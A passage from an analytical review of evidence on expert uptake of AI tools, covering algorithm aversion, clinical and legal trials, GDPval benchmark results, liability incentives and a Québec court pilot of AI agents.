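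The study can't show whether the agent saved anyone time, because nobody did the main task without it. The 30-minute limit also penalises careful people, since applicants normally had several days to finish the job. METR's first trial did compare work with and without AI, and the slowdown it found among experienced developers fits the break-even rule, but it doesn't show which part of using AI caused the slowdown.

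Medicine has more studies to draw on. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, found by searching three databases, of what makes AI decision support more or less effective for clinicians. Each study had at least 30 clinicians, and the factor studied most often was expertise.

| What the studies compared | Result |
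|---|---|
| Improvement in performance with AI | Similar for experts and non-experts in 9 studies, larger for non-experts in 6, larger for experts in 2 |
| Trust in the AI or belief that it helps | Lower among experts in 4 of 5 studies |
| Agreement with the AI's advice | Lower among experts in 5 of 10 studies, no clear relationship in the other 5 |

The first row modestly supports this view. Three times as many studies found larger gains for non-experts as found larger gains for experts, but the most common finding was no difference, and this count ignores each study's size and quality. Two studies also found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues conclude that clinicians as a group may trust the AI about the right amount, since those with the least to gain trust it least. However, individual clinicians often couldn't tell good recommendations from bad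 ones.

Explanations have a mixed record, although they ought to make AI advice easier to check. Of 13 studies that measured their effect on performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, so an explanation can persuade a doctor without making the answer easier to verify.

The review contains little evidence, though, about the time and effort it takes to use a tool. In the 33 studies that measured performance, the main measure was always some form of accuracy, a score or adherence to guidelines, and never time. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics. The rest were surveys or simulations, where no patients are waiting and clinicians usually don't have to log into a second system. Strong, Rogers and colleagues, in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed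 140 studies and found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently across types of task, so this larger set of studies doesn't fill the gap.

### Whether design choices decide adoption

If workflow costs drive rejection, an organisation might be able to predict it before anyone uses the tool. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* (2026) argues for this in clinical AI. It names seven decisions that determine whether clinicians can ever rely on a system, and blames failures on organisations that leave them unsettled. In rough translation, and with the costs each might raise under the break-even rule, they are:

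| Decision | What it settles | Possible cost if handled badly |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow-embedding position | Where and when the output appears | More time asking |
| Decision-rights allocation | Who may accept or reject the output | Duplicate checking |
| Accountability routing | Who answers for a mistake | Defensive checking |
| Error-recovery loop topology | How people find and correct errors | More missed failures |
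| Escalation hierarchy | Who resolves a disagreement | Delay and repeated work |
| Counterfactual visibility | Whether people can see what would have happened otherwise | No way to tell if the tool helps |
| Authority layer | What standing the output has | Paperwork for disagreeing |

The paper argues that when these decisions are unclear, clinicians work around the system and acknowledge alerts only to dismiss them. More training or a more accurate model won't help much.

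The list is useful for a hospital to go through before buying anything, but it is much weaker as an explanation of past failures because it fits almost any of them. To test the list, the paper goes back over 12 published deployments, including a sepsis warning system, and classifies them under the seven headings. Suppose that organisations leave each of the seven decisions unclear half the time, independently of the others. Then 99% of deployments, including successful ones, will have at least one unclear decision (1 − 0.5⁷). Even if each is unclear only a fifth of the time, the figure is 79%. Someone who already knows that a system failed will therefore nearly always find an unclear decision to blame. A fairer test would have people classify successes and failures together without knowing which was which, or predict the outcomes of new deployments.

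A direct test would put the same model into two workflows and randomly assign clinicians or teams to them. One group might use the tool in a separate window and have to explain any disagreement with it, while the other might use it inside the patient record, with links to the evidence and no extra forms. Researchers would measure how long people spent querying the tool and checking its answers, audit the finished work for missed errors, and record who was still using the tool months later. A third group without AI would show whether either version was worth having. Testing a better model in both workflows would let researchers compare the benefits of improving the model and improving the workflow. If people rejected the tool equally in both workflows, even though one took much more time and effort, that would cast serious doubt on the idea that they reject it because using it takes more work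 than it saves.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared two ways of supervising an AI agent through tasks of 8 to 16 steps, such as online shopping and image editing. People confirmed the work either once at the end or at intermediate points chosen by a formula. Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, a saving of 13.5%. People spent more time confirming, but 17% less working out what had gone wrong and 22% less redoing the work. So changing the workflow can change the measured effect of an AI agent, at least on tasks that last about four minutes.

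The other experiment varied how often an AI gave advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports on 455 online participants who each made eight personal finance decisions. Each problem had two good answers, and participants chose one before seeing any advice. They were randomly assigned either an AI that advised every time or one that withheld advice on two of the middle four problems. Participants with the second AI knew it would advise only selectively. Both groups then got advice on the last two problems, where the researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's choice.

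| | AI always advises | AI sometimes abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who accepted the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other participants who accepted it | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden reported by self-rated experts (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden reported by others (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The difference between how experts and others responded is statistically significant, though the small drop among the others could be due to chance. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised, but not when it sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice wears experts down because they have to weigh each recommendation against their own judgment. That fits the lower burden in the table. But they estimate that reduced burden accounts for only about 2.3 points of the 15-point increase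 in acceptance, so most of the increase needs another explanation.

The "experts" were also the roughly one in four participants who rated their own financial skills most highly, and participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention. Some of the experts' refusals did no harm because they had already picked the other good answer, but others left a bad answer in place. The AI's advice was always sound, so no participant avoided a mistake by rejecting it, whereas doctors and engineers sometimes do.

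## The view that experts undervalue accurate tools

Some of the self-rated experts in the personal finance experiment kept a bad answer after the AI had offered them a good one. Psychologists have described this kind of mistake since the 1950s. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes Paul Meehl's 1954 review of 20 studies that compared people's forecasts, for instance of parole violations, with those of statistical formulas. The formulas did better, and a later analysis of 136 studies put their average advantage at 10%. Many professionals still trusted their own judgment. If today's experts are doing the same, an accurate tool can get poor ratings and little use for reasons unrelated to its quality.

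### Abandoning a model after seeing it err

Dietvorst and colleagues studied what makes people reject algorithmic forecasts. In their first experiment, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used application information to forecast how well real business students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Before the paid round, some participants saw how accurate their own practice forecasts were, some saw the model's results, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

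The model missed a student's true percentile by 23 points on average, while participants who could compare its forecasts with their own missed by 27. But people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had watched it beat them. The same thing happened when the task was ranking US states by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice the model's. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person's larger mistakes lowered confidence in that person in only one. The researchers called this reluctance to use the model *algorithm aversion*.

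The participants were mostly students and online volunteers, not experts defending hard-won skill. They also had to accept or reject the model for the whole paid round, whereas a doctor can usually follow a tool for one patient and ignore it for the next. The same researchers, Dietvorst and colleagues, tested the effect of letting people change a model's forecasts in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). They told 288 people that a model for predicting school maths results was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose it when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. Those who chose it under that rule moved its forecasts by less than 5 percentiles on average, and people who had the option to adjust were more accurate as a group.

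In a later experiment in the series, the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect how many people used the model. People seem to want some say in the result, even a small one. Most professional AI tools already give the user the final decision, so the algorithm aversion reported in 2015 should be weaker at work than in the laboratory.

### Laypeople who prefer the algorithm

Other experiments found the opposite preference. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had people make an estimate, see advice and then revise the estimate. They measured the *weight on advice*:

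(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a person weighs 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 153 has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. People gave the same advice an average weight of 0.45 when the researchers attributed it to an algorithm and 0.30 when they attributed it to other people. In another experiment, 88% of participants preferred to base their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than a stranger's, but only 66% preferred the algorithm's estimate to their own.

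These results are compatible with the 2015 results, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. The new results also suggest that some apparent distrust of algorithms is too much trust in one's own judgment. People who receive one other person's estimate would usually do best to give it a weight of about 0.5, but they typically give it 0.30 to 0.35.

Professionals gave advice even less weight. Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 online volunteers. The volunteers favoured advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, while the professionals heavily discounted advice from either source. When the advice was labelled as an algorithm's, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the volunteers'. This is the most direct support here for the idea that expertise itself makes people undervalue a tool. But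 the accuracy result rests on only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was poor, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened.

### Why good advice may not help

Giving advice too little weight wastes some of its value, but how much depends on whether the expert and the tool make the same mistakes. Suppose that neither is biased, that their typical errors are *s* and *t*, and that *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If the expert gives the tool a weight of *w*, the typical error of the combined estimate is

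√((1 − w)²s² + w²t² + 2w(1 − w)ρst)

Take an expert with a typical error of 10 and a tool with a typical error of 8.

| Weight given to the tool | Typical error if mistakes are unrelated | Typical error if mistakes are strongly related (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| 1 (copy it) | 8.0 | 8.0 |

When the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, even an expert who underweights the advice does better than the tool alone. When their mistakes are strongly related, the same expert does better than they would unaided but worse than the tool. In both columns, an expert who takes some advice does at least as well as one who takes none. So if accurate advice brings no improvement, people must also be doing something else wrong.

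In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) identify a second mistake, treating the AI's advice as independent of what the expert already knows. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 20%. The AI, reacting to the same shadow, gives 30%. If the AI's figure were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by about 3.9 and raise the radiologist's estimate to 49%. But if the AI has picked up nothing that the radiologist missed, the estimate should stay at 20%. A radiologist who gives the AI only a quarter of the weight it would deserve as independent evidence still goes up to about 26%, so undervaluing the tool reduces the error from double-counting but does not eliminate it.

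### The radiologist experiment

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. They randomly assigned whether a radiologist saw the image alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. They compared the diagnoses with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the medical conditions have no definitive test. The results were first released in 2023 and the image classifier dates from 2019, so the experiment is best read as evidence about people rather than about current AI.

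By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve their accuracy. The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when it was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

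To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave each source of evidence, where 1 is the correct weight. Radiologists gave their own assessment 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26. In the best-fitting model, they also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. This second mistake would push a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings.

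The experiment supports the claim that experts undervalue accurate advice, but it doesn't follow that they should simply trust it more. A radiologist who gave the AI full weight while still double-counting the image could do worse. The researchers calculated that it would be better to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI. These radiologists didn't dislike the tool. Of the 104 who commented on it, 57 said it was helpful, according to an AI model that sorted the comments. The developers in METR's study mistakenly believed that AI had sped them up, so experts can overrate a tool's effect on their work even if they underrate its advice.

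### Physicians with language models

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran the trial that did most to popularise the idea that doctors waste good AI advice. In late 2023, they randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with or without GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. Each had an hour for up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Graders who didn't know which physicians had GPT-4 marked both the reasoning and the final diagnosis.

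The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

The trial doesn't show that the physicians ignored answers as good as those that scored 92% when GPT-4 worked alone. Many may have received worse answers, because the researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4, while the physicians wrote their own without training. More than a quarter of the physicians had used the chatbot once or never. GPT-4 also worked from case summaries that physicians had prepared, so it didn't have to question or examine a patient.

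Later trials have mostly found that AI helps physicians, though often less than it could. Everett and colleagues designed *From Tool to Teammate* in response to Goh's result, using a version of GPT-4 they built to work with doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but that physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In the follow-up trial by Goh's team on treatment and care decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

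*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) now includes a trial of the much newer GPT-5.4 with 101 physicians. Its cases come from real requests that generalists had sent to specialists. The physicians did better with AI, but they often left out valuable suggestions it made and scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used it exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages per case on average. Wu and colleagues calculate that adding the omitted suggestions would have produced better plans than either the physicians or the AI did.

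The clearest measurement of undervaluing comes from a study in which every physician saw the tool's actual answer, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In it, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 exam-style questions. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Readers can use the published counts to calculate how the physicians would have done under other policies.

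| How the physicians answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Without the tool | 70.8% |
| With the tool, using their own judgment | 82.6% |
| Copying the tool every time | 87.5% |
| Accepting its advice only when it was right | 94.0% |

The physicians gained a lot from the tool but would have gained more by copying its answers. They rejected its correct answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong, and gave up their own correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the tool was wrong. They therefore lost more right answers by undervaluing the advice than by trusting it too much.

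Physicians were more likely to accept the tool's advice, whether right or wrong, when they thought a source supported it. They accepted correct advice 77% of the time when they thought at least one source supported it, up from 34% when they thought none did. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when it didn't. A hospital that added references to overcome doctors' reluctance would probably lead them to accept more wrong advice as well as more correct advice.

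### Pairs compared with the better partner

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), though some combinations did better than either people or AI alone.

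Human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone on tasks that involved making decisions, such as classifying an image. They did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing. Pairs outperformed the better partner working alone when that partner was the person, but did worse when it was the AI.

The pairs still outperformed people working alone on average, so the results don't suggest that experts should avoid AI. These results match the right-hand column of the earlier table, where an expert gains from advice but would gain more by copying it. They would also be consistent with people accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, which is a different failing from undervaluing a tool. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, before most of today's language models existed.

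### Reputation and liability

An expert might know that a tool is accurate and still avoid it for fear of looking incompetent. Dietvorst and colleagues cite 2013 work by Shaffer and others in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. If patients or colleagues react that way, using a good tool harms the expert's reputation, which accuracy tests don't measure.

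More recent evidence is less discouraging. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 laypeople a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for a blood clot. The technician checked the work in a reference book, asked an AI to check it, or worked with an AI that monitored the scan automatically. Average ratings of the technician's expertise were 4.61 with the book, 4.99 when the technician asked the AI and 5.71 with automatic monitoring. Automatic monitoring clearly raised the rating. The difference between asking the AI and using the book could be due to chance, but its 95% interval runs from 0.09 points worse to 0.86 better, so any penalty for asking the AI is likely small.

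The AI in the video was always right, and the viewers were imagining themselves as patients. Fellow professionals might judge differently, and their opinions matter more for a career. But an employer worried about reputations could reasonably make an AI check a routine part of the job, so that using it doesn't reflect on the person.

Liability can discourage use even when nobody thinks less of the expert. Suppose that a doctor who follows wrong AI advice against their own judgment faces a personal cost of *F*, and one who overrides correct advice faces a cost of *O*. If *p* is the chance that the AI is right when they disagree, following it is cheaper for the doctor only when

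p > F / (F + O)

If wrongly following the AI is as bad for the doctor as wrongly ignoring it, the doctor should follow it whenever it is more likely than not to be right. If wrongly following it is twice as bad, the threshold rises to 67%. A tool that is right in 60% of disagreements would then help patients, assuming both errors harm them equally, but the doctor would be safer ignoring it. The doctor in this case hasn't misjudged the tool, so training would not change the decision.

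It is uncertain whether experts face worse consequences for following a wrong recommendation than for ignoring a correct one. They might if courts treat following the AI as a departure from normal practice and ignored recommendations leave little record. But hospitals often record alerts, and ignoring a correct one could badly damage a clinician's defense in court.

In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists lowered their estimates of disease when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This doesn't fit one version of the liability explanation, in which radiologists let the AI raise their estimates but never lower them, for fear of missing something. However, nobody could sue the radiologists over a past patient in an experiment, so liability may have a stronger effect in a hospital.

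### When an override is a mistake

To show that experts are wrong to reject a tool, it isn't enough that the tool beats them on a benchmark. **The tool has to be better on the cases the experts actually handle, with the information available at the time, and in particular on the cases where they reject its advice.**

A doctor who is less accurate than a tool overall can still be right to overrule it. Suppose that for 1,000 patients, the tool is right 900 times and the doctor, working alone, 850 times. In 100 cases only the tool is right, and in 50 only the doctor is. If the doctor overrides the tool in all 150, accuracy is 85%. But if the doctor overrides it in just 60 of them and is right in 45, accuracy is 93%, higher than the tool's 90%. The same could be true of judges who override risk scores.

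Most of the evidence that experts undervalue accurate tools tests that claim only partly. Participants in the business-school forecasting and dermatology studies weren't working on their own cases. Agarwal's X-rays and Wu's requests to specialists came from real patients, but the physicians in both studies knew their decisions wouldn't affect anyone, and the researchers judged those decisions against specialists' opinions instead of what happened to the patients.

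Some AI tools work better with real patients than others. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish trial of breast screening in more than 105,000 women. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%, with no increase in cancers found between screenings. In a colonoscopy trial, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Specialists who dismissed either tool as useless would have been wrong. Sánchez also describes a sepsis warning model already used in hospitals. It scored 0.63 in an independent test, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so doctors who gave its warnings little weight had good reason to.

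*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a large trial of a language model in Kenya, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who are clinicians without a medical degree. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI assistance and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit or none. A clinical officer who saw little use in the assistant may have undervalued it, but the trial can't establish that.

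## The view that the gap is temporary

Most of the trials described so far used models that their makers have since replaced. Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4 in late 2023, and the Oxford study of laypeople used models from 2024. Someone who expects the gap to close can accept all the negative results and still doubt that they apply to current tools.

### How old the evidence is

Models change in the time it takes to recruit for, run and analyse a large trial. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) tested an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models with trial judges in Pakistan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with beginners doing laboratory work. The table compares the dates of these trials with those of METR's first coding trial.

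| Trial | Models | First use in the trial | Date of paper | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's courts | GPT-4 family | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 months |
| METR's first coding trial | Early-2025 coding tools | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 months |
| Wet lab (hands-on biology) | Mid-2025 models | June 2025 | February 2026 | 8 months |

The models are older than the delay suggests, because OpenAI had released the first GPT-4 a year before the Pakistani judges started. Part of that trial's delay came from waiting for annual court statistics. Trials that follow real outcomes usually take longer than trials that time people at a desk, so some of the most informative evidence may also be the most out of date.

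An old result might no longer hold, but to argue that it doesn't, one needs some reason to think that the model's ability was the original problem. In the wet-lab trial, participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues note that newer models built for biology make fewer such errors. But participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and a model that writes more accurate instructions may still be a poor way to show a beginner what healthy cells look like.

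METR's follow-up trial, with estimates that leaned toward a speed-up, is at least consistent with the idea that better tools change the answer.

### Two ways the gap could close

Models could become so reliable that experts need to check much less. Both the checking time *C* and the failure rate *q* in the break-even rule would then fall. The standard is demanding, since in Lijo's worked example checking stopped being worth the time only when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts failed. If the gap closes this way, people should accept a better model even if they have had no training and haven't changed how they work. Checking time should also fall with each generation of models without more errors reaching the finished work. If more errors did get through, less checking could just mean that people had become complacent.

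People could also learn which tasks to hand over, and stop giving the model work that it does badly or that takes too long to verify. In that case, results should improve even between model releases, the mix of tasks should change, and experienced users should do better than newcomers with the same tool. Experts would still rightly refuse it for some kinds of work.

Some evidence suggests that experts can be taught which tasks to give an AI assistant. Mehmood and colleagues gave some judges training specific to the assistant and others only a general course on technology and law. The specific training shifted judges' use of the assistant toward tasks such as improving a text and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify.

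Practice alone may not have the same effect. Between the second and eighth weeks of the wet-lab trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The participants were beginners, who often can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so experts might learn faster. Frequent model releases could slow learning for everyone, because what users have learned about a tool's mistakes goes out of date.

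### What GDPval measures

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, is the most cited evidence that models are closing in on useful work. It covers 44 occupations, from lawyers to film editors, in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI picked the occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mostly of digital work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times.

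Professionals from each task's occupation graded the work on the 220 tasks that OpenAI published. They saw the request and ranked two or more pieces of work without being told which came from a person. Each comparison took over an hour on average. A model's headline score is the share of comparisons in which graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's. *GDPval* acknowledges that the grading was not perfectly blind, because models have recognisable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two graders agreed 71% of the time.

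When OpenAI launched the test in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. Dataquest's *OpenAI launches GPT 5.2 with advanced research capabilities* gives 70.9% for GPT-5.2, which came out that December. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. SiliconANGLE (2026) described GPT-5.5's score as a record in April 2026. The top score rose by 37 percentage points in seven months, less time than the wet-lab trial took to get from its first session to a paper. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate how fast benchmark scores would rise.

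OpenAI's launch pages for later models don't compare them with professionals. *GPT-5.6* (2026) instead gives Elo ratings, which rank models against one another, from a separate version of the test called GDPval-AA. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748, Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. *GPT-6 Astra* lists no GDPval result, so 84.9% remains the latest score from a comparison with professionals in these announcements.

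A grader's blind preference between two documents measures usefulness more closely than an exam score does. The task comes from a real job, and the grader can mark work down for being badly organised or irrelevant, as a client would. The grader also compares the model's work with a professional's, whereas exam leaderboards compare models only with each other.

GDPval leaves out much of what an expert does with a tool. Every request in it comes with its full context. When OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, removing hints such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse and had trouble identifying the context it needed. A busy professional's requests may be closer to the shortened ones. Models also get one attempt and can't ask questions or revise their work, although clients often work out what they want by reacting to a draft. The test excludes tasks that require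 talking to colleagues or using confidential personal data or a company's own software.

Graders also aren't liable for the work, so they can prefer the model's on average and lose nothing when some of it is badly wrong. OpenAI had other experts re-rate the documents that GPT-5 had lost with. They rated most of these as acceptable but weaker than the professional's, or even as better. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic, a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis. If GPT-5.5's losing documents were equally bad, about one in every 220 of all its documents would be catastrophic (a 15.1% loss rate × 3%), and a professional liable for all 220 would have to find it.

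### How the limit moves to a later stage

*Scaling Science* (2026) predicts that as AI makes it quicker to produce hypotheses, the main limit on discovery will become evaluation and feedback from physical experiments. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) write in *The Socratic PAUSE* that AI generates ideas faster than experts can evaluate them, and warn that researchers may feel they understand more than they do.

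Suppose a laboratory thinks of four testable ideas a month and tests all four. With AI, it thinks of eight and, because analysis is faster, tests five. It tests a quarter more ideas, but its backlog grows by three a month. The scientists could truthfully report that the tool saves time and that they are falling further behind. If they begin to resent the tool, bad answers aren't necessarily the reason. But the backlog may do no harm if the extra ideas are poor and the laboratory tests the best ones first.

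The same thing happens within a single task. OpenAI's estimate of the time an expert needs with AI, applied to GPT-5.5's success rate, gives these averages:

| Minutes per GDPval task | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | A model that never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the model's work | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| Redoing failures | 246 | 61 | 0 |
| Total | 355 | 170 | 109 |
| Share spent on review | 31% | 64% | 100% |

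The calculation ignores the model's own working time and assumes that review takes as long as it did in 2025. It also favours GPT-5.5 somewhat, because the model's rate includes ties. On these assumptions, the expert finishes about 2.4 times as fast as they would alone, which would take 404 minutes, but they spend most of the remaining time reading a document they didn't write.

In some fields, software can do part of the checking. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates depending on how well they remove such bottlenecks, and that formal and theoretical subjects will gain first because programs such as Lean can verify a proof automatically. So if the gap is closing, it should close sooner in mathematics than in clinical medicine or law, even with the same model.

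### Causes that better models don't remove

Some reasons for rejecting a tool have little to do with its ability. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes guidance from a committee that advises New York's state courts. Under the guidance, a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and should independently validate its output before relying on it. Even with a more accurate model, the judge would still have to decide the case and check the output.

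Missing digital records are an equally persistent problem, because even a better model can't summarise a file that exists only on paper. IPRI (2025) reports that many of Pakistan's district and lower courts lack reliable internet access, digitised case records or standard data formats. Nobody systematically digitises lower-court opinions, so Mehmood and colleagues had to collect the ones they studied from participating judges as coursework.

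These causes set a minimum time for using a tool, because even with a model that never fails, somebody has to assemble the material and do whatever checking the rules require. As in the break-even example, a minimum of 25 minutes eliminates the savings on a routine order that a judge could write in that time, but it leaves room for large savings on an order that would take two hours. Rules and missing records are therefore reasons to expect rejection to last on some tasks, but not across a whole profession.

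Experts' expectations can also rise as the tools improve. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons, but it rated 254 points lower on GDPval-AA than GPT-5.6 Sol, released less than three months later. On the usual Elo scale, graders would prefer the newer model's work about four times in five. Someone used to the newer model might reject a document that a professional would have been content to deliver in the spring. *GDPval* lists as an advantage that OpenAI could replace the human baseline with stronger models. Experts' ratings could therefore stay flat for years while the measured effect of the tools kept growing.

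### Telling a lag from a lasting gap

A *lag* is a gap that closes as models improve or people learn to use them, even if rules, records and responsibilities stay the same. A *lasting gap* remains after models have improved and people have learned to use them. It can still close if those other conditions change, for instance if a court digitises its files or changes what a judge must verify.

To test whether the gap is temporary, researchers could randomly assign experts an old or a new model for the same kinds of task, under the same rules, and repeat the comparison over several generations of models. They would have to test both models at the same time so that users' learning doesn't distort the comparison. If the gap is temporary, rejection should keep falling toward the level that the tool's remaining errors justify. If it is lasting, rejection will level off while accuracy keeps rising,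 and the remaining refusals will cluster where rules require a full check or records are missing. A single comparison that finds no drop in rejection wouldn't show that the gap is lasting, because two successive models may differ little on the work in question.

The opposite experiment would keep the old model and remove the obstacle. If judges started using a GPT-4 assistant as soon as the case files were scanned, the model's limited ability can't have been the main reason they hadn't used it before. In both experiments, researchers should record how long people spend checking the output, the errors they miss, and whether they choose the tool when they are free not to, rather than rely on satisfaction ratings, which change with expectations.

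Pakistan's courts would be a good place to try this. The assistant there combines a general-purpose model with a separate library of judgments and statutes, so its builders could give a random half of the judges a better model without changing the library or the judges' training. The platform already logs what judges ask it to do, so the builders could check whether those with the better model went back to asking the open-ended legal questions that training had steered them away from.

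## Courts: do training and the choice of task change what judges think of AI?

Judges in the Superior Court of Québec pilot could choose among nine AI agents, each built for one kind of task. The court picked 22 judges (about 11% of its bench) from 42 volunteers, partly at random and partly to get a mix of legal fields, regions and levels of comfort with technology. They used the agents for some or all of the 98 days from December 2025 to March 2026.

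### Scores and use in Québec

Project staff wrote 90 test questions, ten for each agent, and marked the answers themselves. With so few questions, one complete failure lowers an agent's score by a full point, so small differences in score mean little. The citation agent, for example, got nine perfect marks and a zero for inventing an author's first name.

| Agent | Test score (out of 10) | Sessions | Reported growth in use | Share of ratings that were positive |
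|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 9.8 | 154 | +267% | 89.6% |
| Writing assistant | 9.3 | 479 | +565% | 76.9% |
| Civil Code | 9.0 | 54 | +116% | – |
| Bankruptcy Act | 9.0 | 11 | −45% | – |
| Code of Civil Procedure | 8.9 | 67 | +49% | – |
| Citations | 8.8 | 33 | +74% | 90.9% |
| IT technician | 8.6 | 40 | +25% | 90.9% |
| Criminal Code | 7.8 | 17 | −15% | – |
| Family law reference book | 7.0 | 38 | +36% | – |

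The court's own table shows that use of the bankruptcy and criminal law agents fell. The court nevertheless concludes that use of every agent grew, and takes this as a sign that the judges' interest wasn't just due to novelty.

The agents' scores poorly predicted how often judges used them. The Civil Code and bankruptcy agents both scored 9.0, but judges opened the Civil Code agent five times as often, which may only be because few of the 22 judges had bankruptcy cases. The two language tools, for writing and translation, accounted for 71% of all sessions.

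The writing assistant's low rating is harder to interpret because judges chose which answers to rate, and the court suspects that the heaviest users stopped rating routine ones. The court also suggests that judges expected more of the writing assistant and gave it harder work, much as the better model in Li's email example attracted harder requests.

Judges were less impressed with the court's research tools. After two months, 71% of the 17 who answered a survey preferred a different product for legal research, the CAIJ Companion, made by a Québec legal information centre. The court's four statute agents had quoted the right article word for word in every test. But the court had configured them to refuse to interpret the law or summarise long texts, and had told judges not to enter confidential information from ongoing cases. Finding the article is often the quick part of research, and judges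 still had to work out how it applied. So their preference reflects these restrictions more than the underlying model's abilities.

Of the 19 participants who answered the final survey, 15 still favoured some form of expansion in the use of AI. While 84% said the agents helped them do certain tasks more efficiently, 47% said they had to do significant checking before using the answers. The court had no control group, so it can't say whether the time saved exceeded the time spent checking.

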